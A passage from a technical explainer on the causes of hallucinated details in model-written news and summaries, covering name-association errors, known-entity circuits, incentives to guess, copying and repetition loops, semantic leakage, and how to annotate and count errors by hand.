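| Europe | 13.1% | 54.5% | 1.4% | 18.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 71.2% | 4.6% | 44.0% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 35.3% | 1.6% | 15.7% |

BART made the error most often with Asian names, and the rate reached 66% for Vietnamese names in biographies of Japanese people. This doesn't seem to happen because BART memorized particular Wikipedia pages, since the rates also differed when the researchers inserted names from outside Wikipedia, at 2% for French names and 32% for Vietnamese ones.

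Only the name changed in the experiment, so the name caused the wrong nationality. The evidence for a link to pretraining is weaker. Across countries, the error rate rose with the model's ability to guess the country from a name, with a correlation of about 0.8 for both models. But Ladhak and colleagues did not change the pretraining, and they don't know where the associations come from. Some languages may point to a single country more clearly than others, for instance, or some names may have spellings that are easier to recognise.

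PEGASUS made fewer errors largely because it copies more. Its copied passages averaged 8.5 tokens, compared with 2 for BART. But copying isn't the only thing that helps, because when the researchers trained only small modules added to BART, its overall error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7% even though its summaries copied slightly less. Asian names still had the highest error rate. *AdvSumm* (2025) later reduced BART's errors on Asian nationalities with a different training method, though results for a few pairs of countries got slightly worse.

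*You are grounded!* (2020) found that pretrained models also associate some first names with famous people, such as Donald with Trump, and that changing a name in a reading test could change the model's answers. One system in Maynez and colleagues' study summarised an article about the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith and called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentioned UKIP but nobody called Nigel, so the name probably came from Nigel Farage, the party's leader at the time. That system had no pretraining, so it must have learned the association from the BBC articles it was trained on.

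Models can get dates wrong in the same way. In an example from Chen and colleagues, BART summarized an article that dated Ban Ki-moon's re-election as United Nations Secretary-General to 21 June 2011. The summary gave the year as 2007, when his first term began.

In errors of this type, the model tends to add the best-known or most stereotypical fact about a name, often one that the source contradicts. An engineer can test for this cause by repeating the name swap. If a nationality, party or job title in the output changes with the name while the rest of the source stays the same, the model took that detail from the name.

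### Familiar names and stored knowledge

A name can also affect whether a model answers a question or replies "I don't know". Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) analyses these lists with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each list as a sum of a few *directions* from a large set. A direction often matches something recognisable, such as a sentiment.

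Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One direction in the models' activations was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*. The same two directions distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

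The researchers then intervened by adding a multiple of a direction *d* to the list of numbers *x*:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the smallest chat model refuse nearly every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise refused to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name direction works partly by suppressing the attention that normally retrieves facts about a name.

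Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. It stays on for a name the model does not recognise, such as Michael Batkin, but a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that switch it off. When the researchers artificially activated these features in response to a question about Batkin, the model consistently replied that he plays chess.

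The circuit can also misfire without any intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. News stories often mention such people, including local officials, company directors and people who share a name with someone famous. We can only infer that these names cause inventions in summaries, because in both experiments the model answered questions without being given a source.

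Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, came closer to that situation. They gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, both answerable and unanswerable questions. In two of the three tests, the prompt included a passage, and the unanswerable questions could not be answered from it. They compared each model's score for the most likely token that begins an answer with its score for the most likely token that begins an admission such as "I don't know".

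On average, the models still leaned towards an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). Yet the gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, at 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the models had information that the answer was missing but often answered anyway.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues fitted each component of the network with an adjustable gate and searched for the components that affected the decision whether to answer. In the typical model, these were about 5% of all components. Those in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly. Amplifying the later ones as much as a thousandfold left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged, so the fault is not simply that these components are too weak.

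*ReDeEP* (2024) examines answers based on retrieved documents. It distinguishes between attention heads that carry over material from the prompt and layers that add knowledge stored during training. In hallucinated answers, the heads made poorer use of the retrieved text and the layers added more stored knowledge than when the model knew the truthful answer. This is a correlation. The paper also proposes AARF, an intervention that gives the heads more weight and the layers less.

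A familiar name can lead a model to state unsupported biographical details confidently, typically about minor figures or people who share a name with someone better known. To test for this, an engineer can replace the name in the source with an obscure invented one. If the extra details disappear, or the model reports that the source doesn't give them, familiarity probably played a part.

### Rewards for guessing

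Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages of training encourage guesses. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Any such model can also serve as a classifier, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that a model that classifies badly in this way must also generate errors:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

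Here err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, and err<sub>class</sub> is the share that the classifier gets wrong when half of its test statements are valid and half are errors. *V* and *E* are the sets of valid and wrong statements. The ratio of *V* to *E* is small when wrong statements far outnumber valid ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small.

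The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved a related result for a simpler setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

The second stage, post-training, is meant to make the model more useful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. When answers are marked only right or wrong, an answer with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this marking, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

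They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The expected score for an answer becomes

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so an answer with an even chance of being right loses four points on average.

Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from inventing an answer. Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction when they asked it for Kalai's birthday. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

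The mathematical result does not make hallucination inevitable because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The default refusal that Anthropic found in Claude shows that developers already train models against guessing, with partial success. Nguyen and colleagues describe the remaining problem as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because their models answered despite internal signs that they should not. A reward for guessing could produce this behavior, but their experiment doesn't trace it to training.

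Kalai and colleagues classified benchmarks but did not train models under different marking rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did so by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during training and varying the size of the reward. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. This shows that rewards can control guessing, but it does not show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from benchmarks.

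The argument about pretraining is much weaker when the prompt includes a source. A summariser doesn't need to have memorised that the fire was in Leeds, because the city is in the source. The argument also does little to explain intrinsic errors such as "forty", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that search may not help with these.

The argument about marking still applies when the source lacks a detail. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing whenever a search fails to find a confident answer. A summary, unlike an answer to an exam question, can leave the detail out. Whether a model learns to do so depends on how its developers score summaries.

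Chen and colleagues found that making summaries more faithful to the article can lower their ROUGE score, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with its reference. They used an automatic method to replace suspect names and numbers in BART's summaries with ones from the article. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, annotators judged 59.5% faithful, up from 23.8% before the changes. But across all the changed summaries, ROUGE fell from 38.6 to 36.6. Chen and colleagues explain that the references also contain facts the articles don't support, and BART's original score was higher because it had guessed some of them. Some replacements were also wrong, which may account for part of the fall.

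An engineer should therefore suspect the scoring if a model's ROUGE rises during training while its faithfulness stays flat or falls. A simpler check is to add an instruction to the prompt to leave out any name the source doesn't give. If invented names then become rarer, the model had been filling in details because the task seemed to require them.

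## Why words from the prompt come back

A report on the warehouse fire should mention Leeds and the batteries more than once, so it is not a fault in itself when a word from the prompt comes back. Four things that look alike can cause it:

| | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | The text keeps referring to the people, places and events it is about | "Leeds" appears in the headline and in three paragraphs |
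| Copying | The text reproduces a passage of the source word for word | "All forty staff had already left." |
| Looping | The model repeats its own output, sometimes until it reaches the length limit | "The fire began in a store of batteries. The fire began in a store of batteries." |
| Semantic leakage | A word in the prompt shapes a detail that it has nothing to do with | The source mentions batteries, so an invented witness turns out to be an electrician |

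Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, note that names, places and set phrases naturally recur in long documents. In their human-written Wikipedia passages, about 1.1% of four-word sequences repeated an earlier one, but only 0.01% of sentences did, so a repeated sentence is a warning sign. FactGen's claim reconstructor, which rewarded articles from which a model could guess the claim's words, could not distinguish repeated sentences from the normal repetition of names.

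### Copying from the source

Early neural summarisers could write only the words in a fixed vocabulary. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives the example of one such model summarising a CNN story about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidential election. His name was not in the vocabulary, so the summary had a placeholder instead. The article said that his administration would "thwart criminals", but the model handled the rare word "thwart" badly and wrote that the administration would "destabilize nigeria's economy".

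See and colleagues' *pointer-generator* can also copy words from the article. At each step it computes an attention weight $a_i$ for every word position *i* in the source, and a generation probability $p_{gen}$ between 0 and 1. The probability of writing the word *w* is

$$P(w)=p_{gen}\,P_{vocab}(w)+(1-p_{gen})\sum_{i:\,w_i=w}a_i$$

$P_{vocab}(w)$ is the word's probability under the fixed vocabulary, and the sum is the total attention on all occurrences of *w* in the source. Suppose $p_{gen}$ is 0.2, $P_{vocab}$ is 0.01 for both "Leeds" and "Bradford", and 0.7 of the attention falls on "Leeds". "Leeds" then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.562. "Bradford" does not occur in the source, so its probability is only 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002.

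During training, $p_{gen}$ rose from about 0.30 to 0.53, but on new articles it averaged only 0.17. See and colleagues think this is because the model has the reference summary's previous words to guide it in training and only its own words afterwards. The finished system copied whole sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written summaries.

Copying made names and details much more reliable, but it did not prevent intrinsic errors. The pointer-generator's summary of the Nigeria story, which See and colleagues describe as accurate, says that Buhari plans to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". The article locates the violence there and says corruption has plagued the whole country, so the model had joined parts of two sentences. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) traces the factual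 errors of such networks to attention that moves wrongly between parts of the article, which fits this case.

The pointer-generator also repeated itself, so See and colleagues kept a running total of the attention on each source word and penalised the model for going back to the same words. Training with this penalty took about 1% of the total training time and removed nearly all the repetition. They called the method coverage, a word researchers also use for a measure of how much a summary copies from its source.

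Current language models copy words through ordinary attention, without a separate switch for copying. Each layer runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that work together to continue a pattern. For example, if each word is one token, the pair makes "Nazari" more likely to come next after "Amira Nazari praised the crews. Amira".

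1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Nazari" now carries the information that "Amira" came just before.
2. At the second "Amira", a head in a later layer, the *induction head*, compares the current token with this stored information. It finds a match at "Nazari" and puts most of its attention there.
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Nazari" comes next.

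Once the model has written "Nazari", the same steps make "praised" more likely, and so on through the sentence. The rule works for any words. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, they look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and make it more likely to come next. The same heads also seem to continue looser patterns, in which the earlier words are only similar to the current ones.

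In small models built only from attention layers, disabling these heads greatly reduced the model's ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) examined the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. About 3% of them scored 0.3 or more for attending to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and some scored as high as 0.98. Other heads probably contribute to copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which copying declined almost linearly as researchers removed heads, starting with those that copied least.

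An induction head copies from the model's own output in the same way as from the source. If the model invents "John Barker" in the first paragraph of a draft, a later "John" will tend to make it write "Barker" again. Consistent use of a name within a draft therefore doesn't show an editor that the source supports it.

### Repetition loops

A model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself. Suppose it has just finished a sentence about the batteries. Many words could start the next sentence, but the first word of the previous one has a probability of 0.3 and no other word has more than 0.2. The model picks that word, and each later word of the old sentence then becomes even more likely because the words before it match.

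Holtzman and colleagues measured how often GPT-2 Large repeated itself when it continued web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| How the text was produced | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|
| Always taking the likeliest token | 73.66% |
| Beam search, which looks for the likeliest text among 16 candidates | 28.94% |
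| Nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the likeliest tokens | 0.36% |
| Human writers | 0.28% |

The human-written text had a lower average probability per token than the text from beam search. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so a search for the most probable text produces text unlike normal writing. They also found that nearly any phrase, even a random one, becomes more probable each time it is repeated.

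Xu and colleagues measured this effect, which they call self-reinforcement, in a model about the size of GPT-2 Large. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did the same with 3,000 sentences taken from Wikipedia and books or made of random tokens, repeating each sentence 100 times. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than at first. The probabilities then kept rising until they levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, so the sentences the model is most likely to generate are especially prone to loop.

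Researchers still disagree about the cause. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the training objective, which they say gives too much probability to repeats and frequent words. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two other explanations: repetition in the training text and copying circuits such as induction heads. In one experiment, GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. These two explanations may overlap, since repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form. According to the paper, nobody had compared a broad set of independently trained models on the same measure.

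Self-reinforcement persists in newer models. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended Xu and colleagues' measurement to 200 repetitions in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the token that continued the loop had a median probability between about 0.998 and almost exactly 1, depending on the model.

They also show that nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced partly to avoid loops, can make a loop impossible to escape. With a threshold of 0.9, it samples only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Once the next token in the loop has a probability of 0.9, no other token can be chosen. In half the test sentences, every token reached this threshold after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. Changing the decoding procedure can make other tokens available again.

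Few ordinary prompts start a loop, however. With default settings, prose prompts led to loops in none of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. For structured output such as tables, lists and data files, the rates were 21% and 16%. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) gave 3,630 prompts to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and sampled ten responses to each prompt. Only a few percent of the responses fell into a loop that lasted to the length limit. A newsroom that uses a small open model should still watch its results tables and fixture lists more closely than its prose.

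Loops are more common in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave such models competition mathematics problems and had them always choose the most likely next token. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely looped. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, removed most loops, but OpenThinker3-1.5B still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

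*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found loops in open models with up to 31 billion parameters, so a model's size doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them. Some loops are hard to count because a reasoning model can repeat the same argument in different words, as *Circular Reasoning* (2026) points out. None of these studies reports how often the largest commercial models loop.

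Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation for repetition that may also apply to news. Suppose that in the training text the writer moves on to a new step 70% of the time and restates an old one 30% of the time. A model that can't identify the right one among five possible new steps splits the 70% evenly and gives each 14%, so restating, at 30%, becomes the most likely choice. Similarly, a model expanding a one-sentence claim into 250 words could add any of many facts but has little basis for choosing one, while the claim is always there to repeat. This would explain why GPT-2 kept repeating the claim about Iran, although Pipis and colleagues tested only mathematics, other reasoning problems and an artificial path-finding task.

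### Semantic leakage

A prompt can also influence the output without any of its words reappearing. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect *semantic leakage* in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* Their title comes from the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", which GPT-4o completed with "school bus driver". The literal meaning of idioms also affected the model's output. When a prompt described a woman who "got cold feet" about speaking and stayed at home a day later because she had hurt a part of her body, GPT-4o filled in "ankle" as the body part.

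Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts, each containing a concept such as a colour, an animal, a food or an occupation. They paired each with a control prompt that left the concept out. They then ran 13 models at four temperatures, with ten samples per prompt where possible, and cut each output at its first full stop. For each pair, they measured how close in meaning the concept was to the two outputs:

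$$\text{Leak-Rate}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad s_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } sim(\text{concept},\text{test})>sim(\text{concept},\text{control})\\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs, and a model that does not leak should score about 50%.

For the prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o wrote "eucalyptus leaves". Suppose the control prompt, "His favorite food is", produces "pizza", and the similarity to "koalas" is 0.60 for "eucalyptus leaves" and 0.15 for "pizza". The pair scores 1 because 0.60 is greater than 0.15. If ten pairs produce seven wins for the test output, one tie and two losses, the tie counts as half a win and the Leak-Rate is 100 × 7.5/10, or 75%. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so similarities of 0.16 and 0.15 would also score 1.

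Gonen and colleagues used three automatic measures of similarity. BERTScore compares texts token by token, while SentenceBERT and OpenAI's embeddings turn each text into a single list of numbers. For the Llama models, the first figure in each cell is for the base model and the second for the version trained to follow instructions.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
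| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 / 72.6 | 64.9 / 71.7 | 72.8 / 77.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 / 71.5 | 65.1 / 65.2 | 73.6 / 78.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 / 75.4 | 63.2 / 66.8 | 75.9 / 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 / 78.1 | 65.9 / 68.8 | 75.5 / 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 / 76.3 | 68.1 / 71.2 | 75.2 / 77.3 |

Half the pairs would favour the test output by chance, so a score of 76.9 overstates the share of outputs that leaked. If some outputs always leak and the rest split evenly, that share is about 54%. GPT-4o's score also varies by almost 15 points depending on the measure used.

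The instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions on every measure, though the gap for Llama 2 13B was small. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards specific answers over generic ones, such as "eucalyptus leaves" over "pizza", but they didn't test this. The Llama models also tended to leak more at lower temperatures.

Two people who did not know the purpose of the study repeated the comparison for GPT-4o and the tuned Llama 3 70B. They agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Based on their judgments, the Llama model had a Leak-Rate of 66.7, lower than all three automatic scores, so the automatic measures may overstate the effect.

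Leakage also occurred in longer outputs. GPT-4o gave a child named Coral a story full of seashells, crabs and dolphins, and suggested blueberry pancakes to someone who wanted to use a blue pan.

In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the same 109 prompts and on 720 new ones about colours. The smallest model generally leaked least, but the trend was uneven, and the 3-billion-parameter model often scored higher than the largest. On the colour prompts, the smallest model scored about 61% on both of Smilga's measures, where a model that ignored its prompt completely would score 50%. The smallest model often wrote the same continuation whatever the colour, so its low score is not a sign of quality.

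Smilga also points out that Leak-Rate counts justified repetition. One model continued "The house was painted green. She saw a" with "green house". The phrase can refer back to the house, but it counts as leakage because it is close in meaning to "green". The 3-billion-parameter model's high score came mostly from repeating words in the prompt. The objection is less serious for prompts like the one about koalas, where the concept has no bearing on the answer. Leak-Rate would still be unsuitable for news without changes, because a faithful article is closer in meaning to its source than an article written without that source.

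Leakage might occur because the model is building a profile of a person, since someone who likes yellow might also enjoy driving a school bus. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this explanation by assigning the concept to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Across 246 concepts and nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, leakage barely changed. It stayed above 50% in every model, and four of the nine leaked more when the concept belonged to the other person. This counts against the profile explanation, though a model might still treat everything in a two-sentence prompt as relevant.

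A passing mention can also change what a model writes about a person. The same researchers asked for the likely gender of someone who had come across something stereotypically female, such as a cosmetics store they walked past. The share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% with a neutral scene to 34.8%.

More recent models also leak information from the prompt. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared in the stories. A second copy of the model then picked which of two stories went with the word. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and Llama 4 was right 79% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 42% of the time, which also differs from the 50% expected by chance. Small Llama models showed no leakage, while a 70-billion-parameter one reached 84%.

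Leakage varied greatly with the type of text. Short jokes showed none, and five-paragraph essays showed little, except those written by Llama 4. Holtzman and West explain that a story requires many choices of setting, character and event, and the word can leak into any of them.

### From a prompt word to a wrong fact

These experiments did not test news articles written from a source, and Chen, West and Gonen leave long natural texts to future work. The following account of how leakage could cause a factual error in news is therefore an inference.

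Suppose a model is writing 250 words about the warehouse fire and comes to the building's owner, whom the source doesn't mention. Without the source, the model might give "a furniture importer" a probability of 0.04 and "an electric-car company" 0.01. The word "batteries" in the source could raise the probability of "an electric-car company" to 0.15, making it the most likely choice. The article would then state that an electric-car company owned the warehouse, and induction heads would help the model repeat the detail in later paragraphs. An editor might well miss the error, because an electric-car company fits a story about batteries.

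Comparing a phrase's probability with and without the source would not expose the error either. The source raises the probability of "an electric-car company" from 0.01 to 0.15 without supporting the phrase, so the log ratio is log(0.15/0.01), or about 2.7, well above zero.

Two findings make this account plausible. In Ladhak and colleagues' experiment, the association between a person's name and a nationality sometimes overrode the nationality stated in the source. Gonen and colleagues also suggest that leakage could cause wrong answers through *overshadowing*, in which a strong association with one part of a question crowds out more important parts. If leakage grows with the number of free choices, as Holtzman and West's results suggest, an article written from a short claim should be at greater risk than a summary.

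An engineer can extend the name-swap test to other words by generating several drafts from each version of the source. If the owner is usually an electric-car company when the source mentions batteries and a furniture company when it mentions sofas, the detail came from an association with the swapped word.

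## Marking errors by hand

Someone has to find and count the errors before swapping a name in the source can show why they occur. The most direct method is to read each output beside its source and mark whatever the source doesn't support. It takes seven steps.

1. Decide which text is the source and whether annotators may rely on anything outside it.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs.
3. Split each output into atomic claims.
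4. Label each claim.
5. Have at least one other person label the same claims independently.
6. Measure how well the labels agree.
7. Settle the disputes, and keep a copy of the original labels.

### Source only or world knowledge

Annotators can judge a claim against the source alone, or they can also accept it if outside evidence shows it is true. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) used the first rule in *FEQA* and told annotators to avoid using general knowledge. Human writers often include claims that the source doesn't support, as the BBC journalists did in XSum.

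Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) object in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that a source-only rule penalises people for context they add on purpose. In their view, human additions are more often deliberate explanation and model additions are more often fabrication, so treating all additions alike makes models look better than they are.

One study compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. Four automatic checkers split each summary into claims and looked for support in the source and on the web. The human summaries scored higher on average. When the checkers could use only the source, the models scored higher on one dataset, SciNews, in which writers explain research papers to the public. The models averaged 0.741 out of 1 there, and the human summaries scored 0.689.

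On news, however, the human summaries still scored higher under the source-only rule, 0.816 to 0.751. The objection is therefore reasonable for popular science, but these results give little reason to drop the rule for news. For news, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also instructed the models not to include information absent from the articles.

Outside evidence is less useful for news. A web search might show that Leeds has a fire chief called John Barker, but not that he said anything about this fire. For an event on Tuesday night, there may be no other report to check.

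Under a source-only rule, annotators still need to know how much background knowledge they may use to interpret the source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) gives the example of an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Whether an annotator accepts the summary will probably depend on whether they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

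Their solution is a separate label, *Out-Dependent*. If *D* is the source, *E* is knowledge of the world and *s* is the sentence, the label applies when

$$D\nvDash s\quad\text{and}\quad D\cup E\vDash s$$

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Knowledge of the language doesn't count as outside knowledge, so annotators may treat "hurt" as "injured". For each Out-Dependent sentence, they had to cite a reliable web page.

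Ding and colleagues applied their labels to 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries. About 15% were unfaithful and another 9% were Out-Dependent. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were unfaithful and 16% were either Out-Dependent or open to more than one reading, so its error rate could be from 6% to 22%, depending on how one counts the second group.

For news, it is probably best to check every claim against the source and use a separate label for those that are true but not in the source. An editor can then look up or cut these additions, and a researcher can report the error rate with and without them.

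### Claims, sentences and whole texts

A random sample is necessary to estimate how often a model makes errors. Durmus and colleagues left out sentences that a model had copied from the source, since these are very likely to be faithful. That saved work, but their error rates apply only to the remaining sentences.

The warehouse output contains six claims:

| Claim | Supported by the source? |
|---|---|
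| Firefighters were hurt in a warehouse fire | Yes |
| There were forty of them | No |
| It was Tuesday | Yes |
| Batteries were the origin | Yes |
| It was in Bradford | No |
| John Barker, the fire chief, said so | No |

Three of the six are supported, so the output scores 50%. If the unit is the sentence or the whole text, it scores zero. Two changes to the output show how the units differ:

| Output | Claims supported | Sentences supported | Whole texts supported |
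|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| With the number and the city corrected | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Original, followed by "Staff had already left." | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 1 |

Only the claim score rises after the two corrections. But it also rises when the model adds an easy fact and corrects nothing, so padding can make a text look more accurate. The score also depends on how annotators divide the sentence. If "John Barker is the fire chief" and "he said so" count as separate claims, the original scores 3 of 7, or 43%. Annotators should therefore work from the same list of claims.

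Annotators have usually scored the whole text at once. *LongEval* (2023) found this practice in 37 of 44 papers, but also found that annotators agreed more when they judged smaller units.

Each claim also has to make sense by itself. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. One read "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. They used a language model to look for such statements and discarded about 42% of the collection as ambiguous or unverifiable.

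### Classifying the errors

Durmus and colleagues used a decision tree, which asks annotators one simple question at a time:

1. Does the sentence make sense? The annotator sees it without the source. If it is nonsense, such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3", the process stops.
2. Is it grammatical, or does it have minor problems that a reader could easily correct?
3. Is it faithful? The annotator now sees the source as well.
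4. If it is unfaithful, is the information absent from the source or in conflict with it?

Five people answered the first question, and a sentence went on to the faithfulness check only if at least four thought it made sense. The warehouse sentence would pass the first two questions and fail the third. The fourth question has no single answer for this sentence, because "forty" conflicts with the source and John Barker does not appear in it. Labelling each claim separately avoids this problem.

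Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, used a more detailed set of categories. They treat a statement as a *frame*, made up of an event or relation (the predicate), its main participants (the entities) and circumstances such as time and place. An error can occur in any of these parts or in the links between statements, or it can make a statement impossible to check. The examples here are invented.

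| FRANK category | What is wrong | Example for the warehouse fire |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The event or relation | The fire killed three firefighters. |
| Entity | A main participant or its attributes | The fire injured forty firefighters. |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The fire broke out on Tuesday morning. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun or similar word refers to | Three firefighters were injured. They had already left. |
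| Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements | Staff left because three firefighters were injured. |
| Out of article | Information the source doesn't contain | Fire chief John Barker described the fire. |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to have a meaning | The batteries warehouse have injured began. |

An eighth category, "other", accounted for only about 1% of the errors.

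Bradford is again hard to classify because it fits both "circumstance" and "out of article". FRANK's annotators often had the same difficulty with circumstance and predicate errors.

How a procedure handles meaningless sentences also affects the error rate. FRANK counts them as errors, while the *FEQA* procedure removes them before anyone judges faithfulness. A model that writes many of them would therefore look worse under FRANK.

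Pagnoni and colleagues collected labels for 2,250 summaries by older models. Three crowd workers judged each sentence. New workers completed a tutorial and had to score at least 85% on a test. During the job, the researchers inserted sentences with deliberate errors and blocked anyone who caught fewer than half of them.

The most common errors were out-of-article and entity errors on XSum, and entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries have several sentences. Workers easily missed the coreference errors. When two of the three workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third chose "no error" about 70% of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people who have just read the article fill in the missing reference without noticing. An annotator can guard against this by reading the summary alone first and asking who each "he" or "they" refers to.

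### Measuring agreement

If two people label the same claims, the simplest measure is the share on which they agree. But they will agree on many claims by chance, especially when most claims are supported. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person kept the same overall proportions of labels but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose that Ann and Ben label 100 claims:

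| | Ben: supported | Ben: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: supported** | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| **Ann: unsupported** | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

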